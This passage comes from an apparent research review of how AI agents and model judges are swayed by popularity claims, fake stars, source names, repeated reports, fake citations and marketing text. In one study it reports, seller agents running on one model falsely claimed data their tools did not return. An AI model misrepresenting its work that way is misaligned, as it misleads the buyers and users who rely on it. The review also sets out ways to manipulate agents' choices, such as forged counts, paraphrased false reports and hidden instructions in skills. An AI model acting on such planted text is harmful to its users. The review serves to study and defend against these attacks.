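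This sort of text also sways larger models. Saha and colleagues offered agents pairs of skills that differed by one added sentence, which exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was up to date or trustworthy. Four models, including GPT-5, picked the skill with the added sentence in 77.6% of trials on average. None of the sentences was mainly a claim of popularity, so the result is only weak evidence of how agents respond to star or download counts.

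*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a model to repeatedly rewrite one tool's name and description, based on how often agents chose it over four real competitors. The tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to 82% with DeepSeek, but only to 34% with Llama 3.1. A fixed set of claims, including one of over 100,000 users, beat the rewritten text on five of the six models and reached 90% with Grok 3 Mini. A seller evidently doesn't need a sophisticated method to get a tool chosen more often. But because the user count was tested together with other claims, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from it.

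### When the tools really differ

In most of these experiments the competing tools were interchangeable, so the agent's user lost nothing. Wang also tested tools that couldn't do the job. Neither of the two small models ever picked a tool that lacked the required region or language, however much praise it carried. They did worse with numerical limits. When a tool's limit was too small for the task, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file, combined praise raised how often nano picked the tool from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%.

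Li and colleagues found that a tool's functional details can matter more than its name and description. They tested five 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tools that differed in a single respect. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut its share of choices against an otherwise identical tool to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number rather than an email address. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models chose it, even when it was listed second. Claims of popularity probably have most of their effect when a model can't detect a difference between tools that matters to the task.

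Sellers can make those differences harder to see. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had ten real tools for fetching Amazon data compete for 360 questions, and ten Instagram tools did the same. The researchers ran every tool on every question beforehand, so they knew which choices would succeed. They then gave each tool a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description after every round. They told each agent to get its tool selected more often, without mentioning exaggeration or telling the truth.

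The sellers added more and more claims, whichever of the five models ran them. With four of the models, most of the added claims were true and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers listed data that their tools didn't return and copied the wording of the competitors that were chosen most often. The descriptions became so alike that the buyers, Claude Code and Codex, chose by list order instead. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

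Tang and colleagues withheld usage counts from the buyer agents so that they couldn't choose by reputation. An honest count from before the descriptions degraded would have helped the buyers a lot, since four of the ten tools on each platform answered almost nothing. A forged count would also be more valuable to a seller in this situation, because buyers would have little other information.

### The missing experiment

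All the popularity claims above came from a tool's author. A sensible agent should give more weight to a number that the registry displays, because the author can't simply type it in. No published experiment appears to have varied only the stars or downloads that a coding agent sees.

The closest evidence comes from a side test in Wang's exploratory trials, which tested whether a star rating could counter sales language. The rating lowered the share of picks going to the tool with the sales text by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model, so a displayed rating can substantially offset persuasive text. However, the test used an average rating, not a download count. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of coding agents, uses download counts only to draw up its lists of approved and prohibited libraries.

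The missing experiment would be easy to run. It needs a mock registry, much like the mock shops, with pairs of equivalent packages and randomly assigned counts. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that displayed counts influence agents' choices at least as much as the written claims do, with a sharp shift at any minimum set in the agent's instructions, such as "1,000 installs".

### What happened when researchers bought stars

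The evidence on human developers is better. In a survey reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 83% of answers gave stars a usefulness score of 3 or 4 for judging a project's popularity, more than for any other GitHub metric. But in two field experiments reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026), fake stars didn't detectably change what developers installed.

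The first experiment in the preprint *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) began with 622 Python packages that had appeared in the last week of April 2023. The researchers picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them on GitHub. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from a vendor. By the end of the intervention, the median package without bought stars had 19 more stars than the control group's, and the median package with bought stars had 69 more. Downloads didn't differ significantly from the control group's a month later, or at four further checks over the next four months. The extra stars had no detectable effect on contributions to the projects either.

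The second experiment changed download counts. A script downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times, and 19,102 others served as controls. The counts jumped as intended, but downloads by other people didn't increase.

These null results rule out less than they may seem to. Because a few packages have enormous download totals, the second experiment's comparison of averages could reliably detect only effects of about 83% of average downloads or more. The comparison of medians was far more sensitive and could in principle detect about one extra download beyond the 100 that the script added. But the preprint gives the median package's starting count as about 20 in one place and 23,900 in another, so one download could be a 5% increase or almost nothing. In the star experiment, only 25 packages received the larger number of stars. Both experiments would also find no effect if few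 developers ever looked at the counts of such obscure packages.

A few dozen fake stars probably don't lead to widespread adoption, but Shen and Sood say they can't rule out an effect from the much larger and longer campaigns that commercial sellers run. Even a small effect could matter a great deal for security, because an attacker may need only one company to install a malicious package.

### Why agents might respond differently

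Shen and Sood suggest that developers have good reasons to discount stars. A bad package wastes a developer's time and causes trouble, many developers know that stars can be bought, and they can check the documentation, code and change history instead. An agent that installs packages with little supervision may not check any of these. The published version of the study therefore names agentic coding as a setting where the threat may be greater.

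Agents also respond more uniformly than people do, as the shopping experiments suggested. A field experiment with 25 packages won't detect the effect of 69 stars if they impress only one developer in fifty. But if a widely used model always breaks ties in favour of the package with more stars, so will every agent that runs it. Such ties are probably common among new packages with similar descriptions.

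A capable agent with the right instructions could rely on popularity less than people do, because it can read a package's source code in perhaps a minute, while a person needs hours. Whether agents do this in practice probably depends on how much time and money their operators let them spend. The field experiments can't settle this, because they took place in 2023, before agents installed much software.

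### Are popular skills safer?

An agent that prefers popular skills might at least avoid malicious ones, and figures from the security company Snyk seem to support this. In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned all of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh for three critical problems. They found none in the Skills.sh top 100. On ClawHub, they found hidden instructions in 2.6% of skills, malicious code in 5.3% and suspicious downloads in 10.9%, and 13.4% of 3,984 skills had at least one of the three.

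Chance can't explain this difference. If each of the Skills.sh top 100 had a 13.4% chance of having a critical problem, the probability of finding none would be less than one in a million. But the comparison sets the most popular part of one registry against the whole of another, so the cause could be popularity, the registry or both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that the two are difficult to compare because they didn't scan all of Skills.sh. They also used the same 100 skills as examples of legitimate software when checking the scanner for false alarms, so they aren't an independent test of whether popular skills are safe.

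Popularity is not a reliable sign that a skill is secure. Many malicious skills had significant download counts before they were removed, and download counts can be inflated. Even among the top 100 skills on Skills.sh, 5% mishandled passwords or keys and 9% exposed the agent to untrusted outside content.

A fairer test would compare skills at different levels of popularity within one registry. Combining data from different registries is difficult because ClawHub provides download counts while another marketplace, skillsmp, provides star counts (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026).

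Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined 65,175 ClawHub listings from June 2026 in *After the Party*. The most downloaded tenth accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, while 77.86% of skills had no stars and no comments. Having no stars is therefore normal for a skill, good or bad. Downloads are more common, with a median of 515 per skill and an average of about 360 in the less downloaded half, so a few hundred downloads do not show that anyone has publicly vouched for a skill.

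Xiong and Zhang also searched each skill's text for signs of 12 kinds of sensitive access, such as running commands or reading passwords. Skills with at least one comment showed signs of 2.92 kinds on average, compared with 2.32 for those with no stars or comments. Useful skills often need such access, so the difference doesn't mean the skills with comments are malicious, but misjudging one of them could do more damage.

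Xiong and Zhang also checked which skills were still listed three weeks later, and 97.5% were. After adjusting for each skill's age, one standard deviation more downloads, on a logarithmic scale, went with 19% lower odds of still being listed. Among skills created before late March, the odds were 53% lower. Without the age adjustment, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain. Skills can disappear for harmless reasons, and popular ones may attract more scrutiny, so staying listed is only an indirect measure of safety. Still, these results give an agent no reason to treat a high download count as a security check.

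## Whose word do models take when sources disagree?

Models also respond to the names of sources. When two web pages disagree about a fact, the clearest difference between them may be who published each one. Source preference is a model's tendency to favour information or items because of who they come from, when the content is equal. It is harder to measure than the effect of a star rating, because a model's training data includes a lot about real newspapers and shops and may also include the fact in dispute.

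### Two tables and an invented registry

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided both problems by inventing the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, the first table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the second gives 14 August 1987. The model reads both tables and answers a multiple-choice question about the date. The possible sources are government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

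The researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer when neither table had a source. Then they added the sources and measured the change:

preference score = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a 50% chance at first. If that chance rises to 65% when the 1986 date comes from the registry and the other date from a social media user, the score is 15 points in the registry's favour. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out position bias.

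All 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

All the models also leaned towards the more popular source. Schuster and colleagues gave some newspapers a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 and others 100 to 5,000, and gave some social media accounts at least 1,000 followers and others fewer than 100. When they relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just favouring large numbers. The size of a user count in a tool description had not affected GPT-4.1, but that test showed it only one count, and a number may matter more when there is a smaller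 one to compare it with.

### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a majority of weak sources could outweigh a strong one. One table came from a government agency, and the conflicting information came from social media in one of three arrangements.

| Social media information | Sources | Times it appears | Average change in preference score | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
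| Two tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points | Social media |

Suppose that agencies are right 90% of the time and social media users 60%, and that one of the two dates must be correct. If one user contradicts the agency, the agency has an 86% chance of being right. If a second user independently agrees with the first, this falls to 80%, and with six independent users in agreement, the agency's date becomes the less likely one. If the first user only repeats the claim, the chance stays at 86%.

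A careful reader would give a claim made by two users the same weight whether they appear in one table or in separate tables, and would ignore a second copy of one user's claim. The models barely reacted to a second user's name but reacted strongly to a second copy of the text. This is repetition bias, a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once in its input, even when the same source made it each time.

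Repetition therefore works like a popularity signal, and it is very easy to forge. A forger needs only another copy of the same paragraph, not a second account or a second person. Getting both copies in front of the model may take more work, since a search engine might return only one of them. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, and rate a statement as more accurate if they have met it before.

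The experiment tested only models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 72 billion parameters, and they had to answer at once, without reasoning. A model that could reason might notice that two tables were identical and came from the same user. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped somewhat, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The models also had to choose an answer, but when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 gave it a probability of about 20% or less, and 11 still ranked the sources in the same order.

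### Copies in the news

Reasoning can't fully solve the problem without information about where the reports came from. In the example above, the right answer is 80% if the second user checked the date independently and 86% if the second user copied the first, and the text may be identical in both cases. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the content of reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent.

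In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used news reports to test how models handle this. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none. The table shows how many they accepted after reading one or more reports.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
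|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Three copies from different outlets persuaded the two small models far more often than a single report did. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed nearly everything after one report, so copies had little room to raise the rate. Copies persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro 76% of the time, compared with 64% for a single report, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three differently worded reports persuaded it every time. Resistance to copies is therefore little protection, because a forger can have a language model reword a story at almost no cost. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a similar result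 from the GroupQA experiment, in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents.

The result for Llama 3.2 3B seems to conflict with that of Schuster and colleagues, who found repetition bias in the same model even when one source made both statements, but the two tasks differ. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two answers, so a small bias toward repeated text could decide the answer. Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true, and the model could say no. Repetition from one source is probably more likely to mislead a model that has to choose between conflicting claims than one that can reject a claim.

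Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten forged copies than after three, and prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4.

Copying is also common without forgery. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found near-copies of 18.9% at other outlets. Most were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. A model that counts each article as a separate confirmation will be overconfident even if nobody is trying to fool it.

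Newer models can get the arithmetic right if they know how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how correlated errors from the same source were. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are pure copies.

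When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without special instructions. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse. Telling it to count each source once made its answers more accurate when the reports were copies, so it had probably been treating copies as extra evidence.

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model how the reports are related, and knowing the relationship may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* tested models on medical papers, some of which came from the same clinical trial, and found that the models gave those papers too much credit. Shao and colleagues cite this study and *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as evidence that a model can recognise a cue about a report's origin or its source's reliability and still not use it.

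### Names that models already know

When sources have real names, a model's choice between them reflects what it has learned about those names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, on news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Each model chose the better of two items that had the same meaning but different source names, and the study counted how often the models chose each source. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had almost no preference.

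Many of these preferences fit the subject, and a person who knew the sources would make similar choices. Models picked a paper from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. They picked Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

The models used credentials less sensibly. Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with facts about them, such as their age or number of followers. Models rated an outlet differently when the prompt gave its founding year instead of its age in years, though both give the same information. Some models preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing articles.

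Schuster and colleagues found that models consistently preferred sources with more followers, perhaps because they compared accounts with almost no followers to accounts with thousands. Khan and colleagues used the follower counts of real outlets, many of them large, and the difference between five million followers and fifty million is weak evidence of accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, the model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Showing the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and so did swapping the names without changing the articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still pick an article with a right-leaning perspective if it carried one of those outlets' names. Without swapping the names,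 researchers could easily mistake this reliance on outlet names for a preference about the articles' politics.

### What happens in live search

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that run their own web searches. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select any number of them.

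Real search results differ in quality, so Song and colleagues paired results that met exactly the same user requirements but came from different websites. A separate model checked which requirements each result met, without seeing its source. The researchers also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared the paired results at the same position. They then used these comparisons to estimate a score for each website. A score of +10 means that the agent would select a website's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable ones from an average website.

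All 12 models preferred Walmart (scores from +11 to +25) and arXiv, where researchers post papers (+16 to +34). Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. Among hotel results, scores for Facebook ranged from −19 to −52.

These preferences could outweigh a difference in how well the results met the request. Song and colleagues compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected just one of them. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agent selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and types of request). It did so 2% of the time when the websites were swapped, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either website.

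The 68% probably overstates how often users lose out. Among the 20 websites that appeared most often in product searches, most models avoided six: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. None of these sites is mainly a shop. An agent looking for something to buy may be right to choose a Walmart listing that misses one requirement over a Facebook post that meets them all. The data fit this reading, since an avoided website usually affected the choice more than a preferred one did. The models' different treatment of Booking.com and Expedia is harder to justify.

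A second experiment shows that the displayed source itself affects which result models choose. Song and colleagues took pairs of results that met the same requirements, removed the websites' names from the text, and swapped the web addresses. In shopping, models chose the same text 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it had a preferred website's address than when it had an avoided one's. The gain was 9 to 21 points for academic papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, though the hotel gain wasn't statistically significant for three of the models.

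The agents could read only a title, a short extract and a web address, and couldn't open the pages. This makes the source more important than it would be for an agent that can check the price or read the paper. But many searches end with a choice from the list of results.

### Where the preferences come from

Song and colleagues showed that training can make a model prefer one invented source over another. They made up pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of real products with these names attached. The training rewarded the models for choosing the product that better met the user's request. Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of the pairs.

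The researchers then offered the models products that met the request equally well. Averaged over three pairs of invented shops, the models picked the favoured shop 70% to 75% of the time, up from about half before training. When that shop's name had been on the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they picked it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split in training, they had no preference. Nobody had rewarded the models for choosing a shop, but when the split was uneven, the name had helped them identify the better product.

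Real preferences may have formed in the same way. Among the websites that appeared most often, those whose results met more of the users' requirements tended to have higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.78 for shopping, 0.68 for academic papers and 0.60 for hotels. The correlations suggest that many of the preferences have some basis in fact, though they don't show what was in the models' training data.

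How often an outlet appears in training text doesn't seem to explain how models rank it. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared more often than CNN or the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high. Khan and colleagues also found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, so the later stages of training must matter too. This fits the experiment with invented shops.

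Agents also use the source to guess missing information. In one example from Song and colleagues, a user wanted a Mandalorian shirt for under $50 and neither result showed a price. The agent chose the Walmart result over the eBay one because of "typical Walmart pricing". When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products in a set of such pairs, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often. For Tulu 3 8B, the share fell from 88% to 59%, so guesses about price explained most of the preference. For Qwen3.5 27B, it fell only from 96% to 94%, so something else explained nearly all of the preference.

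### When a name deserves trust

A source's name is good evidence if the source has been reliable on the subject and the agent can't check the item itself. In the invented-shop training, Kelto's name was four times as common on the better product as on the worse one, a likelihood ratio of 4. An agent that knew only the names should always pick Kelto, and would be right 80% of the time. But the name is much weaker evidence once the agent can see how well each product meets the request. If the products are equally good, picking Kelto doesn't hurt the user, though it's unfair to Varnis. The user gets a worse product if the agent still picks by name when the text shows that the other product is better.

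The source's name also has to be genuine. Schuster and colleagues' registry didn't exist. It was only a line of text above a table, but the models still gave it more weight than a newspaper. Anyone who can write text that a model will read can add such a line, like the Wirecutter recommendation in the shopping experiments.

False claims of expertise can also mislead models. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each with an answer endorsed by a person described as having one of four levels of expertise. The higher the stated expertise, the more often endorsements of wrong answers misled the models, and the more confident the models became in their wrong answers. Academic titles had little effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a professor is no more likely than anyone else to know a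 fact such as Sarah Kim's date of birth.

Attributing a false report to a well-known outlet doesn't always make models more likely to accept it. Metales and colleagues put the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News on their false reports, and none of the four models accepted more of them than when the outlets were invented. When the three reports were identical, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer.

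Forgers can also imitate a name. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its real handle on X, @apfactcheck. The model apparently didn't connect the handle with the organisation. An impostor whose handle looked more like the full name might therefore do better than the genuine account. Khan and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't test fake handles.

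A web address supplied by the search service is harder to fake than a typed name, because a forger would need control of the website. But many trusted websites publish other people's work. Outside sellers list products on Amazon and Walmart, and anyone can put up a site on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service that all 12 models in Song and colleagues' study scored above average for academic searches. A forger who publishes on one of these sites gets a genuine address and whatever weight the model gives it.

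## Do review text and confident prose persuade models?

Wording is the easiest credibility cue to fake. Anyone with a language model can add citations, exact figures and a confident tone to a false claim in seconds, then publish it anywhere, including on a trusted website. In some experiments, models hardly respond to these features, while in others one added sentence changes a large share of their choices.

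### Evidence for a disputed question

The best-known negative result comes from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave models questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. For each question, they collected paragraphs from Google results, some supporting "yes" and others "no". The model read one of each and answered using only those two. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model gave the answer it supported, across at least five opposing paragraphs and in both orders. The dataset for LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model from 2023, had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words.

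Wan and colleagues first looked for features of a paragraph that were associated with a high win rate. Readability and varied vocabulary were not, but similarity in meaning to the question was strongly associated with it in every model except GPT-4. They then had another model edit the paragraphs that supported "yes", and compared each edit with a trivial one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the text sound more objective either had no effect or lowered the win rate. Opening the paragraph with a line saying which question the text was about raised it substantially.

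Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important. Ignoring references isn't clearly a mistake, because the models couldn't look them up, and a reference that the reader can't check is little evidence for a claim. The models' response to the opening line is harder to defend, since such a line is as easy to add to a false page as to a true one.

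The result may also understate the effect of style, because some edits rewrote the whole paragraph and the editing model may have made the argument less clear while adding the references. The tested models are also old. GPT-4, probably the strongest of them, was the exception on relevance, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

More recent work on a related task found large effects of tone. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested whether a note naming a wrong answer would make Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, give up a correct answer. Ni used 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. The note was either flat ("The answer is B") or hedged ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure"), and it came from a professor, the session organiser or another participant. Flat notes caused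 more errors than hedged ones, and notes from the professor or the organiser caused more than notes from a participant. Each difference was between 10 and 27 percentage points.

A false argument misled the model far more often than a confident tone did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a persuasive rationale for each wrong answer, and when the note and this rationale came before the question, the error rate rose from 1% to 67%. Without a rationale, the note caused the most errors when it came just before the model answered, with an error rate of 22%. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, but Ni had switched off its longer thinking mode, which might have caught some of the errors.

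Persuasive false arguments now take little effort to produce. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a study of how misleading evidence affects models, automates the work with three roles. One writes social media comments that imply a false claim without stating it, a second assesses how authentic they look, and a third uses that assessment to make them more credible. Dates are even easier to fake, since a forger can just put today's date on a page. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models facing conflicting evidence followed the more recent item more consistently than the one described as more reliable.

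### Models as judges of other texts

Developers often use one model to judge other models' answers, usually by showing it two answers and asking which is better. An agent comparing two products or web pages does much the same thing, so the biases of judge models can help predict how agents will respond to text.

According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that invented references and rich formatting swayed both model and human judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured 12 biases in six models. To test authority bias, they added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of two answers. To test bandwagon bias, they told the judge that most people, for example 90%, preferred one of the answers. They then counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

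GPT-4o gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time when it judged an unchanged pair twice, and 78.7% of the time after a fake citation appeared. The difference of 13.8 percentage points roughly measures the citation's effect. The other figures, also in percentage points, come from the same subtraction.

| Judge | Fake citation | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 24.4 | 21.8 |
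| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| GLM-4 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 5.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 12.5 | 19.4 |

These figures are approximate, because the repeated judgements came from a larger set of questions and a verdict can change against the cue as well as towards it. Even so, a claimed majority moved every judge by at least 13 points, while the effect of a fake citation ranged from almost nothing to 24 points. The size of the majority made little difference to most judges. Web addresses swayed the judges less than book references and quotations did.

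The judge's written explanation sometimes gave the fake citation as a reason for preferring an answer. The models didn't look for this authority bias unprompted, but when Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for biases in the judging prompts, each identified it 84% of the time.

Newer judges have improved on one of the two biases. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of the tests on five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also corrected the original data, which always showed the better answer first and so made judges that favour first answers look accurate. They called a judge biased only if a cue clearly changed at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than a plain repeat did. None of the five was biased by a claimed majority, but they reacted to fake citations and emotional language at least as much as the older judges did.

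Models may learn to ignore a claimed majority more easily than a citation because the claim stands out. In these tests, it is a separate sentence about the answers, while a citation is part of an answer. Real citations often accompany better answers, so training probably encourages models to favor them somewhat.

Cheaper judge models are more easily swayed. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. Several still chose the answer that most people supposedly preferred. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The low price of these models gives companies whose agents make millions of small comparisons a reason to use them.

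Prestige can also mislead strong models. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) had models review academic papers with added affiliations such as Google DeepMind or MIT. The affiliations reduced accuracy in every model tested, by as much as 32.5% with Gemini 3 Pro.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, gave answers lower scores when they contained phrases expressing certainty or doubt, and that doubt lowered scores more. This fits Ni's result, because the flat note also gave an answer without any comment on how sure its writer was. The penalty for doubt falls mainly on honest writers, who admit when they are unsure, because a forger can leave the doubt out.

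### Persuasive product descriptions

A few words of marketing can greatly affect which products a model recommends to shoppers. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave models ten fictional products of one kind, such as coffee machines, each with a price, a rating and a description. A user asked for suggestions, and the model could recommend any number of the products in any order. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet work a marketing message into the target product's description and paraphrase the other nine so that the target wouldn't stand out. They repeated the request 100 times.

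The table gives the results for coffee machines. Each entry gives the average percentage-point change in how often the model recommended the product, followed by how many of the ten products had a statistically significant change.

| Message | LLaMA 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with buyers | +20.3 (3) | +10.6 (5) | +9.8 (4) | none |
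| Discounted | +19.0 (2) | +12.7 (6) | +37.4 (5) | +10.0 (2) |
| Backed by an authority | +5.3 (3) | none | −20.0 (1) | +14.5 (2) |
| Nearly sold out | −22.0 (6) | −13.5 (6) | none | −15.0 (1) |
| For an exclusive group | −27.8 (9) | −23.9 (7) | −30.1 (9) | −23.7 (10) |

The averages leave out products without a significant change, so they overstate the typical effect. The most consistent result is that claims of exclusivity backfire. That may be sensible, since a product meant for a select few doesn't suit a general request well. Claims of scarcity also hurt or had no effect, as in ACES.

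Blunt claims of popularity worked better than subtle ones. Marketing experts added one sentence to each product description, such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" Claude 3.5 recommended all ten products more often, by 25 points on average, and Claude 3.7 recommended eight more often, by 42 points. Filandrianos and colleagues estimate that a claim of popularity makes up for a rating 0.27 stars lower. Adding the sentence is free, while a product with 100 reviews and an average of 4.3 would need 63 fake five-star reviews to raise its rating by that much.

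Claiming a discount, on average about 26%, also helped products more than halving their actual price without telling the model. But the model never saw the old price, so a half-price coffee machine looked cheap, not discounted. The messages still had effects when Claude 3.7 could reason before answering, and when the models were told to focus on product features.

Effects were smaller with real Amazon listings. Adding a claim of popularity to a laptop's description significantly increased how often Claude 3.5 recommended it for only three of the ten laptops, with rates rising from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13% and from 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer, at about 900 characters for dog chew toys compared with 220 for the fictional coffee machines, and they already contain a lot of marketing.

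These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models still show the weakness. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* found in 2026 that claims of authority and popularity still made shopping recommendations less reliable, while sales pressure such as "Flash Sale ends soon" had different effects on different models. Popularity claims also still swayed the small GPT-5.4 models when they chose between tools. It is less certain how far these findings apply to the assistants that shoppers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most of this research sends questions written by researchers directly to the model instead of through the consumer product.

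### Planted reviews

Praise from buyers should carry more weight than praise from the seller, which gives sellers a reason to plant reviews. No published experiment appears to have mixed fake reviews with real ones and measured how much the fake ones sway a model that reads reviews to recommend or summarise products.

Research on fake reviews and recommenders has mostly dealt with attacks on training data. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats fabricated reviews mainly as a way to corrupt the data from which a recommender learns. If a model reads the reviews when a shopper asks, the forger doesn't have to wait for retraining. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) comes closer to this second case, with claims such as 96% satisfaction across more than 5,000 "verified reviews", but it puts them in the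 product description, so they still come from the seller.

Indirect evidence suggests that planted reviews would persuade models. In an experiment by Metales and colleagues, three differently worded false news reports persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, and a batch of fake reviews also repeats one claim in different words. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could distinguish model-written reviews from real ones. A model reading a page of reviews will therefore probably give the fakes about the same weight as the rest.

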